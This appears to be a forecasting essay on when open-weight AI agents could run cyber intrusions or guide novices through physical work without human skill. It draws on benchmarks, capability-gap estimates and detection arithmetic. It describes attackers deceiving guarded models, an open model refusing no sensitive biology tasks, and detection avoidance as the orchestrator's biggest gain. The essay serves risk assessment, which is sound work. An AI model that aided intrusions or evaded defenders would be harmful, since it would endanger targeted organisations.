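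### What people think will remain for humans to do

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) comes closest to predicting that orchestration will replace the skilled attacker. The company, a large US government contractor, found that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network. It concludes that AI can do much of an intrusion alone, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its test doesn't establish how often an unskilled operator using the model would complete every stage.

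Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to manage teams of agents "between trips to the coffee machine". Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so agents that help a little with many tasks could transform it. The attackers Saxe describes are still managers who know what a good intrusion looks like and can buy access and move money through existing specialists.

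Booz Allen also argues that risk should be assessed for the whole system, meaning the model together with its scaffold and tools. That fits Saxe's view fairly well, because someone has to build the scaffold, although others can then copy it. The main disagreement is over the few decisions that remain for people. A skilled attacker is no longer necessary if a beginner can make those decisions by approving whatever the agent recommends. But if the decisions require someone who can spot a bad recommendation, attackers still need skill to supervise the agent. The 2025 espionage campaign is evidence for the second possibility, because its operators had to catch Claude's invented findings.

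A more sceptical view is that judgement and practical knowledge will remain limiting factors. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Each model had a workspace and roughly the background a new employee would get, and made one attempt without help. None could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

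The last finding matters most here, because an attacker who can't get a guarded model to do the work needs an open-weight orchestrator. But Epoch's standard is high, since a research group rejects a chart with one wrong number. A criminal may accept a messy program that works once. I expect each view to be right about different work. Agents would replace human skill where a program can test the result, people would still supervise where defenders respond, and practical limits would remain where someone has to work by hand.

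### How far behind the available orchestrators are

An attacker can deceive a model with safeguards and risk losing access to it, or run a less capable open-weight model that won't refuse the whole goal. Estimates of the capability gap between the two vary depending on who measures it.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. The model scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

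Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that open-weight models were only about three months behind on 3 December. The best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same general score as Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier.

The two estimates differ partly because they concern different models. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, after Epoch's analysis. Such gaps also grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind a month later.

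The subject of the tests seems to matter more. On AISI's simulated networks, Kimi matched a closed model from June. That puts it four to five months behind in cybersecurity at release, compared with two months on Raschka's general index. One reason may be that closed models jumped ahead in this field. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier cyber trend. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another, that training open models on closed models' outputs passes on less of the hacking ability. Neither explanation means the gap will always be wider in cybersecurity, and it was narrower for GLM-5.2. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested that model in July, it matched a closed model from December in general ability and one from February in cybersecurity.

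The choice of benchmark can also change the forecast. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag may be longer on private benchmarks because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, but faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate the private figure.

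A lag of a given number of months also represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's tasks, and calculates that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

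Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is hard to believe, and it shows the risk of extending a trend fitted to a few releases.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the general gap would be about six months instead of three, though nobody could recall the models already downloaded.

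An attacker also needs hardware to run the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the best models from up to a year earlier. For someone who can't rent larger machines, a 12-month gap is a better assumption than a three-month one.

### Software with automatic tests

Suppose a program has to complete software jobs that take a skilled programmer 40 hours, and has to succeed 80 percent of the time. Under Ord's constant failure rate, the model running it needs a 50 percent time horizon about 3.1 times as long as the job, or 124 hours, against the 27 hours in METR's November results. With D as the doubling time and G as the open-weight gap, both in months, the wait is

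t = D × log₂(124/27) + G

The logarithm, which is the number of doublings needed, is 2.2, so each month added to the doubling time delays the result by 2.2 months. Each month added to the gap delays it by one month. Longer jobs need more doublings, so the doubling time matters more for them relative to the gap. The table counts from 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Guarded model, no gap | 3-month gap | 6.5-month gap | 12-month gap |
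|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | October 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 5.5 months | November 2027 | February 2028 | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| 7.2 months | March 2028 | June 2028 | September 2028 | March 2029 |

METR's own curve adds one to three months to the top row. These dates also apply only to work as tidy as METR's tasks, and messier work could add much more. If the useful horizon were twenty times shorter, as the figures from inside AI companies suggest, the top row would shift almost 16 months later.

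For some smaller jobs, an open-weight model has already removed the need for human skill. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as a controlled test in which the model worked autonomously. The conditions suited the model because a fix shows where the flaw is and a program can check whether an attack works.

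To show that AI agents had crossed the 40-hour threshold, researchers could give novices and experts the same open-weight scaffold and the same harmless projects. Both groups' programs would have to pass hidden tests about 80 percent of the time. The scaffold would also have to write its own tests as it worked, because someone who can write good tests for a week-long project already has much of the skill the scaffold is meant to replace.

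Cost is unlikely to delay this for long. Stronger safeguards could delay an attacker who relies on a guarded model, but they would not affect the cases in the other columns. If fixes for published software were delivered faster, attackers would have less time to use a flaw, however good the orchestrator was.

### Long operations against defenders

An operation that lasts for weeks requires an orchestrator that can keep a plan going, change it when defenders respond, and avoid detection. AISI's simulated networks test the first of these. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts in the spring of 2026, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

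Open-weight models did not get as far on the same network. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack the hacking skill for one step or because they lose track of the plan, and only losing track of the plan would be a failure to join the steps.

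The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on three networks with stronger security, although neither model finished the hardest one. That is a large advance for a model anyone can download. The earlier networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them overstates what the same model could do to a well-run company.

This rough forecast assumes that the best closed model had a 50 percent horizon of 20 expert hours in April 2026. Reaching 160 hours, or about four working weeks, would take three doublings. If each doubling takes 4.7 months, AISI's figure, a closed model would reach 160 hours in June 2027 and an open-weight model five months later, in November 2027. At the older estimate of eight months per doubling, the dates would be April and September 2028. If open-weight models trail by seven months instead of five, each of their dates would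 be two months later.

A larger token budget can bring the date forward. The Decoder reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on cyber tasks with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that horizons double every 5.7 months, so using five times the tokens lengthened the horizon as much as about ten months of progress would. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 succeeded only one time in ten, each success would cost about $460 on average, which is small by the standards of organised crime.

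Detection is a much stronger constraint. Suppose an operation has 100 steps, and each has a 1 percent chance of triggering a response that ends it. An orchestrator that makes no mistakes will finish only 37 percent of the time, and one that would otherwise succeed half the time will finish about 18 percent of the time. If the chance per step is 0.1 percent, the orchestrator that makes no mistakes will finish 90 percent of the time. An orchestrator can therefore gain more from learning to avoid detection than from improving its technical skill, and defenders can gain much by responding to slightly more alarms.

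This limit matters less to an attacker who will accept any victim and can try the next one. When an attacker wants a specific target, a failed attempt may also warn the defenders. Defenders can use strong models too, and sometimes get them first. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had comparable models.

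The clearest sign that joining no longer needs human skill would be novices succeeding about as often as professionals when both use the same unmodified open-weight scaffold. The test would have to use practice networks that the scaffold's builders had never seen, with human defenders who can investigate and shut out an intruder. If only professionals were tested, their success would support Saxe's prediction about managers but would not show whether beginners could do the same job.

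### Physical work

Better models are already improving the advice a beginner could get. On Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, in which models reason about 60 photographs of three IKEA builds, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. In biology, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models. The model refused none of the sensitive tasks in that evaluation.

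Neither test requires anyone to build anything. The missing capability is guiding a beginner successfully through the manual steps, including diagnosing failures from what the beginner notices and reports. No published horizon trend covers this, so a date calculated as it is for software would be falsely precise.

We can still estimate how much a better orchestrator would help. In the earlier 20-step example, where a beginner does half the steps by hand, an attempt succeeds only 35 percent of the time even with a perfect orchestrator. To raise that to 80 percent, the beginner would need to get each manual step right almost 98 percent of the time, rather than 90 percent.

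A beginner who can tell when the project has worked can also reach an 80 percent chance of success by repeating it. This takes seven attempts with an orchestrator that gets each of its own ten steps right 95 percent of the time, and four with a perfect one. If each attempt takes a month, the perfect orchestrator saves three months. A shorter doubling time or a smaller open-weight gap would make that saving available sooner but not larger, unless the new model also improved the beginner's manual work.

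Materials, equipment and failed attempts cost money, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. These obstacles slow people down equally, however good their plans are. A randomised trial on a harmless project, with independent judges examining the finished product, could change this forecast. If beginners guided by an open-weight orchestrator succeeded nearly as often as trained people, and much more often than beginners with ordinary manuals, practical skill would no longer be the main limit for that kind of work.
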